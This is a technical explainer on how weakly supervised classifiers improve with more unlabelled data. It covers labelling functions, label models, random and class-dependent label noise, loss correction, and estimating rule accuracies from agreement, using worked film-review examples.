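# How weakly supervised classifiers improve with more unlabelled data

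## Weak labels, unlabelled data and learning curves

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, for example film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Most classifiers learn from examples labelled with the right answer. A *clean label* is one that counts as correct for the task, usually because a careful human annotator gave it. Each clean label takes time and money to produce, and more of both when the annotator has to be a doctor or a lawyer.

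Weak supervision means training a classifier on *weak labels*, which are cheap but may be wrong. They can come from a rule of thumb, a crowd of paid amateurs, the hashtags under a photograph or a less accurate model. Because each label costs very little, the training set can grow about as fast as anyone can collect unlabelled items.

### From raw reviews to a test score

Suppose an engineer has an archive of film reviews without star ratings or other labels, and wants a classifier that tells positive reviews from negative ones. The engineer knows which words reviewers often use, so writes three rules as short programs. The praise rule returns "positive" if a review contains "excellent", "wonderful" or "loved". The complaint rule returns "negative" for "terrible", "boring" or "waste". The recommendation rule returns "positive" for "recommend". A rule that finds none of its words returns nothing.

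Each of these programs is a *labelling function*. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) gave the usual definition in *Data Programming*. With two classes, a labelling function gives each item +1 or −1, which are votes, or 0, which means that the function *abstains*. Word lists are the simplest kind. Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*, also include look-ups in a database of known facts, off-the-shelf tools, models built for a related task, and crowd workers, each of whom counts as one noisy function.

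Here are the three rules at work on six invented reviews. A dash marks an abstention.

| | Review | Praise rule | Complaint rule | Recommendation rule | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An excellent cast. I recommend it. | positive | – | positive | positive |
| 2 | Terrible script, and a waste of two hours. | – | negative | – | negative |
| 3 | I expected something boring and loved every minute. | positive | negative | – | positive |
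| 4 | A boring plot that I cannot recommend. | – | negative | positive | negative |
| 5 | The book was wonderful. The film is not. | positive | – | – | negative |
| 6 | Two hours I will never get back. | – | – | – | negative |

The three middle columns form the *label matrix*, with one row per item and one column per function. *Coverage* is the share of items on which a function does not abstain. It is 50% for both the praise rule and the complaint rule, and 33% for the recommendation rule. Together, the three rules cover five of the six reviews, or 83%. *Overlap* is the share of items with at least two votes (reviews 1, 3 and 4, so 50%), and *conflict* is the share of items on which the votes disagree (reviews 3 and 4, so 33%). The documentation of Snorkel, an open-source package for weak supervision, defines these terms the same way.

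*Accuracy* is the share of a function's votes that are right, ignoring abstentions. The praise and complaint rules each get two votes out of three right, and the recommendation rule gets one out of two. Computing accuracy requires the true classes, which are in the last column of the table. The archive has no such column, so the engineer can compute coverage, overlap and conflict on the whole archive, but not accuracy.

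The mistakes in the table have a pattern. "Cannot recommend" triggers the recommendation rule every time it occurs, however many reviews there are. The result is a *systematic label error*, a wrong label that recurs on a recognisable kind of item or that several functions share. A crowd worker who hits the wrong button once in twenty reviews, whatever the review says, produces *random label errors*, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends on nothing about the item except possibly its true class.

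Real rule sets look much like the invented one. In *Denoising Multi-Source Weak Supervision for Neural Text Classification*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2020) wrote rules for 20,000 training reviews from the film site IMDb. At least one rule fires on 87.5% of the reviews, and 74.5% of the resulting labels are right. In *WRENCH*, a benchmark of 22 weakly labelled datasets, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) report that each of the five rules covers, on average, 23.6% of the reviews, overlaps with another rule on 11.6% and conflicts with another on 4.5%.

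When labelling functions disagree, a majority vote can't settle ties such as reviews 3 and 4. A *label model* is a statistical model that estimates how accurate each labelling function is and weights its votes accordingly. Suppose it estimates that the praise and complaint rules are 80% accurate and the recommendation rule is 60% accurate. Assume also that the two classes are equally common, that the rules err independently of one another within each class, and that abstentions carry no information. A vote from an 80% rule then multiplies the odds of its class by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a vote from a 60% rule by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Review 1 comes out positive at odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. Review 4 comes out negative at odds of 4 to 1.5, or 73%, which is correct. Review 3 stays at 50%. Review 5 comes out 80% positive, which is wrong, and reweighting can't reverse the result because the review has only one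 vote.

A label model can estimate the accuracies of labelling functions from how often they agree, without knowing the true classes. Under certain assumptions, these estimates provably improve with more unlabelled items.

The last component is the *end model*, the classifier that learns from the merged labels and predicts from an item's features, here the words of the review. It can train on hard labels (review 4 is negative) or on the probabilities. With probabilities, the training penalty for review 4 is 0.73 times the penalty if the review were negative plus 0.27 times the penalty if it were positive, so uncertain labels influence the model less. Review 6 has no votes, so it has no label, and Snorkel's introductory tutorial drops such items before training. The trained end model can still classify review 6 because it takes every word as input, not just the seven on the engineer's lists.

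To measure the end model's accuracy, the engineer needs a *test set* of cleanly labelled reviews that were not used in training. This is true even for systems promoted as needing no hand-labelled training data. In *Snorkel*, the paper that introduced the package, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) assume a clean test set and a small clean development set for use while writing the rules. The IMDb test set in *WRENCH* has 2,500 reviews, so an accuracy score of 85% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, however many unlabelled reviews are used in training.

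### Prompts in place of word lists

Labelling functions are now often questions to a language model. In *Language Models in the Loop*, Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) build each function from a prompt template and a label map. The program pastes the item into the template, and the label map turns the model's answer into a vote or an abstention. In their spam example, the question is whether a comment asks the reader to do something. "Yes" becomes a vote for spam, and "no" becomes an abstention because plenty of spam makes no request. For the film archive, the question could be whether the writer would watch the film again, which might well produce a vote on review 6 even though it contains no trigger word.

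A language model can also write the rules. In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a model a description of the task and a list of the classes, and it returns small keyword programs, which they filter for reliability. These programs take almost no compute to run, whereas prompting a model to label the items directly takes one call per item, which matters to anyone who plans to label a billion of them.

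### Three settings that share the raw material

Several lines of research use unlabelled data, and "more unlabelled data helps" means something different in each. So far, the film archive example belongs to the setting with only heuristic labels. The classifier is trained without clean labels, and the unlabelled reviews become training examples once the rules have been applied to them.

*Semi-supervised learning* starts from a few clean labels and many unlabelled items. The engineer might pay for 200 careful labels, keep a million unlabelled reviews beside them, and write no rules. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) formally defines the data as one set of items with their classes and a second set of items without them. The second set can help only through what the items look like, for instance which reviews resemble each other. One common method is self-training,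 in which a classifier trained on the 200 labels predicts the classes of the other reviews, and the engineer adds its more confident predictions, called pseudo-labels, to the training set.

In the remaining setting, one model, the teacher, labels data for another, the student. The teacher is often the larger model, as in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), where a language model labels posts about computer security for a student classifier. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) gave its name to the reverse case, in which a stronger student trained on a weaker teacher's labels becomes more accurate than those labels.

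These categories overlap. In the semi-supervised set-up just mentioned, a large pre-trained model can also add its own guesses for every item. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a benchmark on international accounting standards, includes a training set of 4,930 pairs on which three language-model judges all agreed. This can be described either as model labelling or as three labelling functions combined by a label model that abstains whenever they disagree.

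### What "more data" can mean

In weak supervision, "ten times more data" can mean ten times more items collected, ten times more items that receive a label or, loosely, ten times more labelling functions. The IMDb review dataset has 20,000 items, of which about 17,500 receive a label, and 5 labelling functions. A dataset of text messages for spam detection in the same benchmark has 4,571 items and 73 labelling functions, but only about 1,850 items receive a label because the average function labels fewer than one message in a hundred.

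The number of labelled reviews, the number of rules and the accuracy of the labels do not necessarily grow together. If the engineer collects another 20,000 reviews of the same kind, the number with a label rises to about 35,000, but the number of rules stays at five and the share of wrong labels stays roughly the same. A sixth rule adds no reviews and can only raise the share that get a label, though it may also introduce a new kind of mistake or outvote an old one. Writing a rule also takes more thought than collecting reviews. The 2016 paper on data programming builds on this difference. It holds the number of labelling functions, or rules, fixed while the unlabelled set grows, whereas the crowdsourcing theory it uses for comparison lets the number of workers grow without limit.

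### The learning curve

A *learning curve* plots test accuracy or test error against the amount of training data. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) define its value at size n as the error on new items after training, averaged over many randomly drawn training sets of that size. Many people also use the term for a plot of error against training time on one fixed dataset, which Viering and Loog call a training curve.

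Let n be the number of items that receive a label and go into training. A simple formula for the error is then

error(n) = standing bias + C × n^(−g)

The *standing bias* is the part of the error that remains however much unlabelled data one adds. C sets the size of the part that shrinks, and the exponent g sets the *rate* at which it shrinks. With g = 1, that part falls like 1/n, so doubling the data halves it. With g = 0.5, it falls like 1/√n, and halving it takes four times the data. With g = 0.25, halving it takes sixteen times the data. If the rules label a constant share of the items the engineer collects, coverage affects only C, so counting collected items instead of labelled ones changes C but not the rate or the standing bias.

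*Excess error* is the error of a trained classifier minus that of the best classifier in the class considered. Suppose the best classifier that works by adding up a score for each word gets 5% of reviews wrong. A trained classifier of that type with an error of 12% has an excess error of 7 points. With clean labels, one usually hopes that the excess will shrink towards zero. With weak labels, it may stop shrinking before then, and the standing bias is the 5% plus the excess that remains. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) names wrong labels, in either the training data or the evaluation data, as a likely cause of such a floor. A floor caused by wrong labels in the evaluation data is partly an illusion, since even a perfect classifier would seem to make mistakes.

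The formula is a convenient summary, but it does not hold for every learning curve. Viering and Loog find that a power law with a constant added often fits measured curves well, though not always better than other formulas. It tends to fail for very small training sets, where a classifier may do no better than guessing. In *LCDB 1.1*, a large database of learning curves on tabular data, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found that about 14% of curves either rise somewhere instead of falling steadily or break the usual pattern of diminishing returns by a statistically significant margin.

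Even when the formula holds, comparing classifiers at one size can mislead. Consider two invented classifiers for the film reviews. The rules behind classifier P make many random errors, so it starts badly, but its standing bias is only 6%. Its error is 0.06 + 6 × n^(−0.5). The rules behind classifier Q make fewer errors but repeat them on the same kinds of review, and its error is 0.15 + 1 × n^(−0.5).

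| Labelled reviews | Error of P | Error of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| 10,000 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 100,000 | 7.9% | 15.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.6% | 15.1% |

The curves cross at about 3,100 reviews. An engineer who tries both on 1,000 reviews will reasonably choose Q, but at 1,000,000 reviews will have a classifier that makes more than twice as many mistakes as the alternative. Increasing the data another tenfold, to 10,000,000 reviews, would improve Q by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

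## Random label errors and why more data cancels them

Classifier P in the last table goes from 25% error to under 7% because most of the errors in its labels are random. Random errors go in both directions, and with enough labels they average out. The number of labels needed depends on how often the labels are wrong. Whether the errors average out at all depends on the learning method and on whether they affect both classes equally.

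### The same flip rate for every item

In the simplest case, each label is wrong with probability e, regardless of the item, its class or the other labels. This is *symmetric noise*, and e is the *flip rate*. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate it with a customs official who learns to spot smugglers from the results of luggage searches. The results are sometimes wrong, because a search misses contraband or an innocent traveller is carrying someone else's.

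Take all film reviews with the same features, and let p be the share that are truly positive. A positive label comes either from a positive review with a correct label or from a negative review with a flipped one, so

share labelled positive = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

share labelled positive − 1/2 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 1/2)

When e is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so the labelled share is on the same side of 1/2 as the true share. A classifier that picks the more common label for each kind of review therefore makes the same choices as it would with clean labels, so the best classifier stays the same. When e is exactly 1/2, each label is equally likely to be right or wrong, and when e is higher, the more common label is the wrong one.

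Random label errors weaken the signal, so the engineer needs more labels to detect it. Suppose that 60% of the reviews containing the word "slow" are positive, which is 10 points above one half. With e = 0.3, 54% are labelled positive, only 4 points above one half. A share estimated from n labels has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. For the signal to be twice the standard error, the engineer needs 100 clean labels or 625 noisy ones. With e = 0.45, the signal is 1 point and the engineer needs 10,000 labels.

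In general, label errors multiply the signal by 1 − 2e, while the standard error falls with the square root of n, so the data needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². The *effective sample size* of n noisy labels, meaning the equivalent number of clean ones, is therefore n × (1 − 2e)².

| Flip rate | Signal left | Noisy labels per clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 |
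| 30% | 40% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 |
| 45% | 10% | 100 |
| 49% | 2% | 2,500 |

In the learning-curve formula, symmetric noise therefore changes only C. With g = 0.5 and e = 0.3, the part of the error that shrinks with more data is 2.5 times as large at every dataset size, while the rate and the standing bias are the same as with clean labels. The table can also be used to compare label prices. If a clean label costs a dollar, labels with a 30% flip rate are the better buy below 16 cents each.

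How many clean labels a weak label is worth depends somewhat on the measure used. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), a paper on medical images, uses the fraction of a clean label's information, as defined in information theory, that the weak label carries. For two equally common classes and e = 0.3, this makes a weak label worth 0.12 clean labels, compared with 0.16 by the formula above.

Angluin and Laird turned the argument into a guarantee. Their learner has N candidate rules, one of which is right about every item, and picks the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels. A candidate that is wrong on a share d of items disagrees with a label when the candidate is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. That happens at a rate of d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e, which equals e + d(1 − 2e). The right candidate disagrees at rate e. Any candidate with an error above some tolerated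 level t disagrees more often, by at least t(1 − 2e). The sample only has to be large enough to reveal that gap for all the candidates at once, and

2 × ln(2N/δ) / (t² × (1 − 2e)²)

labels will do, where δ is the chance of failure that one accepts. For a million candidates, t = 10% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 3,500 labels without noise, 21,900 at a 30% flip rate and 350,000 at 45%.

These upper limits are loose, since a simpler argument shows that about 170 are enough when the labels are clean. But they depend on e in the way derived above, and the number of candidates has little effect, since a thousand times as many raises the requirement by about 40%.

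The learner can pick the candidate with the fewest disagreements without knowing the flip rate. It can then estimate the rate, because the right candidate disagrees with a share e of the labels. More data doesn't reduce the computing time needed to find the best-fitting candidate. Angluin and Laird prove that this search can be intractable even when each rule is just a list of conditions that must all hold, although they also give a fast method for one important family of rules.

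### When one class has more errors

Now suppose crowd workers label the reviews on a form where "negative" is ticked by default. In their hurry, they leave it ticked for 40% of the positive reviews, but they never mislabel a negative one. This is *class-dependent noise*. The errors are still random label errors because, within each class, they don't depend on the text.

Let a be the flip rate of positives and b the flip rate of negatives, with a + b below 1. The share labelled positive is now b + (1 − a − b) × p, which exceeds one half only if

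p > (1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b)

When the flip rates are equal, the right-hand side is one half, as before. When a = 0.4 and b = 0, it is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A classifier that predicts the more common label will then classify a review as positive only if its true probability of being positive is above 83%.

More data makes this worse. Suppose 75% of a group of similar reviews are positive, but workers label only 45% of them positive. With 100 labels from the group, a majority will be positive by luck about one time in seven, and the classifier will get the group right. With 1,000 labels, that happens less than one time in a thousand, so the classifier almost always converges on the wrong answer.

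The added error depends on how many items fall between the two cuts. If nearly every review is plainly positive or negative, hardly any do, and the noise adds almost nothing to the standing bias. If one review in ten falls between the cuts and has a 70% chance of being positive, the classifier errs on 70% of those reviews instead of 30%, which permanently adds 4 percentage points to its overall error.

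The damage can be repaired because the label errors don't change the order of the items. A review with a higher true probability of being positive is still labelled positive more often, so moving the cut is enough. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives the shifted cut and gives two ways to undo the shift during training. One is to weight mistakes by the observed label. In the example, a mistake on a review labelled positive gets a weight of 0.7 and a mistake on one labelled negative gets 0.3.

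The other is *loss correction*, which replaces the training penalty with one that is right on average. Write L(positive) for the penalty that the classifier's current prediction would incur if the review were positive, and L(negative) likewise. The corrected penalties are

label positive: [(1 − b) × L(positive) − a × L(negative)] / (1 − a − b)

label negative: [(1 − a) × L(negative) − b × L(positive)] / (1 − a − b)

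For the pre-ticked form, a negative label keeps its ordinary penalty, and a positive label counts as 1.67 × L(positive) − 0.67 × L(negative). If four out of ten truly positive reviews are mistakenly labelled negative, those four contribute 4 × L(negative). The six labelled positive contribute 10 × L(positive) − 4 × L(negative). The total is 10 × L(positive), the same as ten correct labels would give.

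Natarajan and colleagues prove that with this correction the error can approach the lowest possible as the amount of data grows. However, the correction divides by 1 − a − b, which increases the variance of the penalties. With symmetric noise, the variance grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², and Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) use this to derive the effective sample size in *Scaling Laws Revisited*.

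Natarajan and colleagues got mixed results on six small benchmark datasets. On the heart disease dataset, loss correction reached 83% accuracy when they flipped 20% of the labels in each class, and 84% when they flipped 30% in one class and 10% in the other. When they flipped 40% in each class, accuracy fell to 57%, about the same as always guessing the more common class. The dataset has only 270 patients, and at that flip rate their labels are about as useful as 11 clean ones.

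The correction needs both flip rates, though in these experiments moderate errors in them did little harm on average. Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that scored best on held-out data, which also had noisy labels. This is safe when the noise is symmetric, because the classifier that agrees best with the noisy labels is also the most accurate. It may not be safe when the rates are unequal, since the classifier with its cut at 0.83 would score best on held-out labels from the pre-ticked form.

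### Which methods find the best classifier

Symmetric noise doesn't change the best classifier, but a learning method may still fail to find it. Statisticians call a method *consistent* if its excess error goes to zero as the data grows. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, worked out which of three standard methods remain consistent under label noise.

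The k-nearest-neighbour method takes a majority vote among the k training items most similar to the new one. It stays consistent for any flip rate e below one half, provided that k grows with the amount of data, but more slowly than it. Its excess error comes mainly from random variation in the vote and from differences between the neighbours and the new item. Symmetric noise multiplies the first part by 1/(1 − 2e)² and doesn't change the second. With the best choice of k, the method needs 6.25 times as much data at e = 0.3 as it would with clean labels, which matches the simple derivation. Support vector machines, which look for a boundary with a wide margin between the classes, also stay consistent in the version that Cannings and colleagues studied.

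When labels are flipped at random, linear discriminant analysis usually doesn't reach the lowest possible error, however much data it has. It estimates the size, centre and spread of each class from the labels and computes a straight boundary from those estimates. In one of the paper's simulations, 10% of items belong to the rarer class and 30% of labels are flipped. Only about a fifth of the items labelled as the rarer class really belong to it, so the estimated centre is far off. The boundary keeps its direction but shifts to the wrong position. The best possible error is 7.0%, while the limit for this method is about 8.6% by the paper's formula. At that limit, the classifier misses 84% of the rarer class, compared with 54% for the best classifier. If the two classes are equally common, the shift disappears.

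Boosting builds a classifier in steps, giving more weight to the items it has got wrong so far. It has trouble with random label errors because many of those items are mislabelled. Natarajan and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that a large family of boosting methods is ill-suited to random label noise.

### Experiments with neural networks

None of these theorems covers deep neural networks. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues ran the best-known early test of these networks in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each of them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the most extreme mixture has about 11 correct labels in every 101, compared with about 10 if all the labels were random. A convolutional network trained on this mixture still classified 91% of correctly labelled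 test images correctly. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with 10 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one, the best network reached 85%. On the larger ImageNet collection, with 5 for each, the right class was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Including the images with random labels, the training set had to grow from 22,000 to 510,000 images, a factor of about 23. The squared law predicts a factor of about 21.5, because the signal falls from 1/11 to 1/51 of its full strength.

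Rolnick and colleagues attribute the result to how networks train. Each step averages the corrections from a batch of examples. The corrections from random labels roughly cancel, leaving those from the slight excess of correct labels. Consistent with this, larger batches made their networks more robust. When they skewed the wrong labels towards particular classes, at 20 noisy labels per clean one, accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. With more than two classes, then, correct labels can be a small minority as long as they clearly outnumber each alternative.

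A network pretrained on a large body of text depends less on its labels. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model of 395 million parameters, small by current standards, to answer multiple-choice questions about messages such as support tickets. A language model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels. They corrupted some of these labels and tested the model on 1,065 uncorrupted items. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on counts of short runs of words and letters.

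| Training labels | Pretrained model | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10% changed at random | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20% changed at random | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40% changed at random | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20% changed to one easily confused option | 79.4% | 75.8% |

Their learning curve for uncorrupted labels shows how much data these losses amount to. The pretrained model reaches 83.5% with roughly 1,100 uncorrupted examples and 78.1% with roughly 450. So labels with a 20% flip rate were worth about 40% as many uncorrupted labels, and those with a 40% flip rate about 16%. The formula for two classes gives 36% and 4%. The 4% is too low here because most of the questions had three or more options, so random errors were spread over several wrong answers. With three options and a 40% flip rate, the right label is still 40 points more common than each wrong one, and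 squaring that gives 16%. The data aren't precise enough to give this close match much weight, since each noisy figure for the pretrained model comes from a single training run.

When Khan and Misri assigned all the wrong labels to one confusable option, the loss was 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 when they scattered them. Some of the extra loss comes from a weaker signal, which more data would make up for, but some may come from a shifted decision boundary between the two options, which more data wouldn't correct. They ran this test with only one amount of data, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

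Noise also distorted the model's confidence. With uncorrupted labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy, and with 40% of labels changed, it was 24.3 points below. The first formula in this section predicts this downward shift, because noisy labels pull every probability towards the middle. Anyone who uses the probabilities has to correct for the shift, even where the predicted labels are right.

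Subramanyam and colleagues measured the effect of a different kind of noise by training language models from scratch with half the words or word pieces scrambled in up to 50% of the texts. They report that quality mattered much less than theory predicts, with fitted exponents of 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for ordinary text. But those exponents describe the effect on the training objective. Dividing them by the exponent for the amount of data converts that effect into an equivalent change in data, and gives about 0.7 for translation and 1.0 for ordinary text. For ordinary text, scrambling half the examples was therefore about as bad as throwing them away. Flipping half the labels in a two-class problem would be far worse, since it would leave nothing to learn from.

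### Memorised errors

Averaging cancels label errors only if the classifier pools the labels of many similar items. A classifier that memorises each label separately doesn't benefit. For example, the nearest-neighbour method with k fixed at 1 copies the label of the most similar training item. If the classes are perfectly separable and 30% of labels are flipped, the copied label is wrong 30% of the time, whether there are a thousand training items or a billion. A vote among 3 neighbours reduces the error to 22%, and a vote among 25 reduces it to below 2%.

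Many neural networks are large enough to fit random labels if they are trained on the same examples often enough. Rolnick and colleagues' networks mostly didn't, but the researchers picked the best of several learning rates for each noise level, and the best rate was generally lower when there was more noise. Khan and Misri trained on each example only four times.

If the noise is symmetric and the flip rate e is known, an engineer can check for memorising without clean labels. Cannings and colleagues use the fact that a classifier's disagreement with fresh noisy labels equals e + (1 − 2e) × its true error. The one-neighbour classifier above disagrees with 42% of fresh labels, so its true error is (0.42 − 0.3)/0.4, or 30%. A perfect classifier would disagree with about 30% of the training labels, so a network that agrees with 98% of them must have learned at least 28 of the 30 wrong labels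 in every hundred.

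## Estimating the accuracy of rules from their agreement

Loss correction requires the flip rates, which aren't known in advance for keyword rules. A label model can estimate them from the label matrix, because rules that are usually right agree with one another more often than rules that label at random. This is the basis of the best-known theoretical claim about weak supervision, that under certain conditions a classifier improves with more unlabelled items at the same rate as it would with more cleanly labelled ones.

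### Taking labels and accuracies in turn

An early label model comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) dealt with patient records, in which many entries are subject to error. Their paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimates each observer's error rate even when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

Each observer in their model has an error matrix, which lists the probability of every response for every true class. This matrix contains two unknown numbers when there are two classes and twenty when there are five. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation of a current version for crowd workers, describes two alternating steps. The first uses the error matrices to calculate how probable each class is for each item, and the second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the matrices. This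 procedure, called expectation-maximization (EM), repeats until the estimates stabilize.

Suppose rules A, B and C vote on every film review and are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Each rule is equally accurate on both classes, the rules err independently, and the classes are equally common. The engineer sees only how often the rules agree. In a very large archive, all three agree on 36% of the reviews, B and C outvote A on 18%, A and C outvote B on 20%, and A and B outvote C on 26%.

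EM, which Dawid and Skene describe as a "slow but sure way" to the answer, can start from the majority vote. A agrees with the majority on 82% of reviews, B on 80% and C on 74%. These estimates of accuracy are too high because each rule helps to decide the majority it is compared with. The next step uses them to reweight the votes. Where B and C outvote A, their label now has a 71% probability of being correct (odds of 2.5 to 1) instead of being treated as certain. Recalculated with the new probabilities, the accuracies are 78%, 75% and 67%. After six rounds they are 77%, 72% and 61%, and the estimate for A has only just begun to rise back towards 80%.

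In this example, knowing the exact accuracies makes little difference to the labels. The majority vote is right on 78.8% of reviews. A label model with the correct accuracies always outputs A's label, even when B and C both disagree with it, and is right on 80%. The model's probabilities are more useful than its labels. When B and C both disagree with A, the model gives A's label a probability of only 53%, so those reviews have little influence on the end model.

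### Solving for the accuracies directly

For two classes, there is a shortcut. With votes coded as +1 and −1, a vote multiplied by the true class is +1 if the vote is right and −1 if it is wrong. The average of this product over all reviews is

a = 2 × accuracy − 1

which is 1 for a perfect rule, 0 for a coin toss and negative for a rule that is wrong more often than right. Now multiply the votes of two rules. Because the true class squared is always 1,

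vote A × vote B = (vote A × class) × (vote B × class)

If the rules err independently, the average of the right-hand side is the product of the two averages, a(A) × a(B). The average of the left-hand side is the share of reviews on which the rules agree minus the share on which they disagree, which the engineer can compute without knowing any review's class.

Rules A, B and C have a values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A and B agree on 62% of reviews, A and C on 56%, and B and C on 54%, so the average products are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third cancels B and C:

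a(A)² = 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36

This gives a(A) = 0.6 and an accuracy of 80%. The same calculation gives 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, call this the triplet method and build a label model, FlyingSquid, on it. With more than three rules, they solve every suitable group of three and take the mean or median of the answers. When they instead used a single randomly chosen group for each rule, performance fell by 23.8 points on average. Because the method needs only averages and one formula, it was about 170 times faster than an earlier label model on tasks with simple structure.

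### What agreement can't settle

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. With only rules A and B, the accuracies are not identifiable, because the average product of 0.24 fits *a* values of 0.6 and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, or 0.48 and 0.5. More reviews would make the estimate of the average product more precise, but would not determine which pair is correct.

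Even with three rules, the label matrix looks the same whether the rules are fairly good or equally bad in the opposite direction. Rules with accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40% have *a* values of −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, and the products are again 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The engineer has to assume which case holds, and usually assumes that the rules are better than chance on average. That assumption is safe for rules based on words like "excellent" and "boring", but harder to defend on a subject where people's rules of thumb might mostly be wrong.

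Some rules also share errors, so they agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) presents a label model called MeTaL that handles such rules. The engineer lists which rules depend on each other, and MeTaL builds its equations from the remaining pairs, then checks whether they have a unique solution. Consider four rules, where A depends on B and C depends on D. The usable products are AC, AD, BC and BD. Doubling the a values of A and B and halving those of C and D leaves all four products unchanged, so the products can't determine the accuracies. Adding a fifth rule that is independent of the others would make the accuracies identifiable.

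The triplet formula also fails if accuracy differs between the classes, even when the rules err independently within each class. Suppose three crowd workers use a form with "negative" ticked by default, and each mislabels 40% of positive reviews and no negative ones. If the classes are equally common, each worker is 80% accurate, so the average product of two workers' labels (coded as ±1) should be 0.36. It is 0.52 because all their errors fall on positive reviews, so the formula overestimates their accuracy at 86%. MeTaL avoids this by using covariances, which subtract the agreement that comes from the workers' general preference for "negative". Here the covariance is the correct 0.36. MeTaL combines it with the share of reviews that are positive, which it takes as known or estimates separately, to get the correct accuracy for each class.

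This matters for keyword rules because most of them vote for only one class. The praise rule and the recommendation rule from the film archive can only vote "positive", so they never disagree, however inaccurate they are. The useful evidence about such rules is how often they fire on the same reviews, compared with chance. Ratner and colleagues report that one-sided rules are the most common kind in practice, and that modelling them properly added 2.8 points of accuracy on average in their experiments.

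### How many items the estimates need

An average product computed from n reviews has a standard error of about 1/√n. That is small compared with 0.24 but may not be small compared with 0.08, which the formula for A divides by. The table shows the estimated accuracy of A when the product for B and C is one standard error too high or too low and the other two products are exact.

| Reviews | Standard error | Estimated accuracy of A |
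|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 70%, or no valid answer |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 75% or 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 78% or 82% |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 79.4% or 80.6% |

With 100 reviews, B and C can easily disagree more often than they agree. The formula then makes a(A)² negative, and ignoring the minus sign would give an accuracy of 110%.

Weak rules therefore need much more data than good ones. For three rules with 80% accuracy, about 600 reviews are enough to estimate each accuracy with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Three rules with 55% accuracy need about 30,000. Rules that vote on few items also need more data. If two rules each vote on 1% of items, independently of each other, they both vote on one item in 10,000. In the spam dataset with 4,571 text messages and 73 rules, a typical pair of rules would then have less than one message in common.

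When rules are good and have high coverage, the engineer needs relatively few reviews to estimate their accuracy well. After 100,000 reviews, the engineer knows the accuracy of A to within about a percentage point, and further reviews barely change the merged labels. Those further reviews can still improve the classifier, but almost entirely by giving the end model more examples to learn from.

These estimates assume that the rules' accuracies stay the same as data comes in. In simulations where the accuracies drifted back and forth over time, Fu and colleagues got better estimates from a window of recent items than from the whole history. A twenty-year archive of film reviews may therefore hold fewer items useful for estimating accuracy than its size suggests.

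### The data programming theorem

In their 2016 paper on data programming, Ratner and colleagues turned the argument into a guarantee for the end model. In the simplest version, each labelling function has one coverage and one accuracy, errors are independent, and the two classes are equally common. Coverage lies between 30% and 50% for every function, and accuracy between 80% and 90%. There are m functions, at least 2,000 of them. For an error parameter ε, the theorem requires

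(356 / ε²) × ln(m / 3ε)

unlabelled items. The estimated accuracies then have an expected squared error of at most ε² per function, and so do the estimated coverages. The end model is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and converts the sum into a probability. Its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss for such a model by at most χ + ε/(27ρ). Here χ is the error left over from the end model's own training, and ρ is the strength of a penalty on large weights.

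Apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor, the number of items n needed to reach error ε is proportional to 1/ε². The error therefore falls as 1/√n, the standard rate for clean labels.

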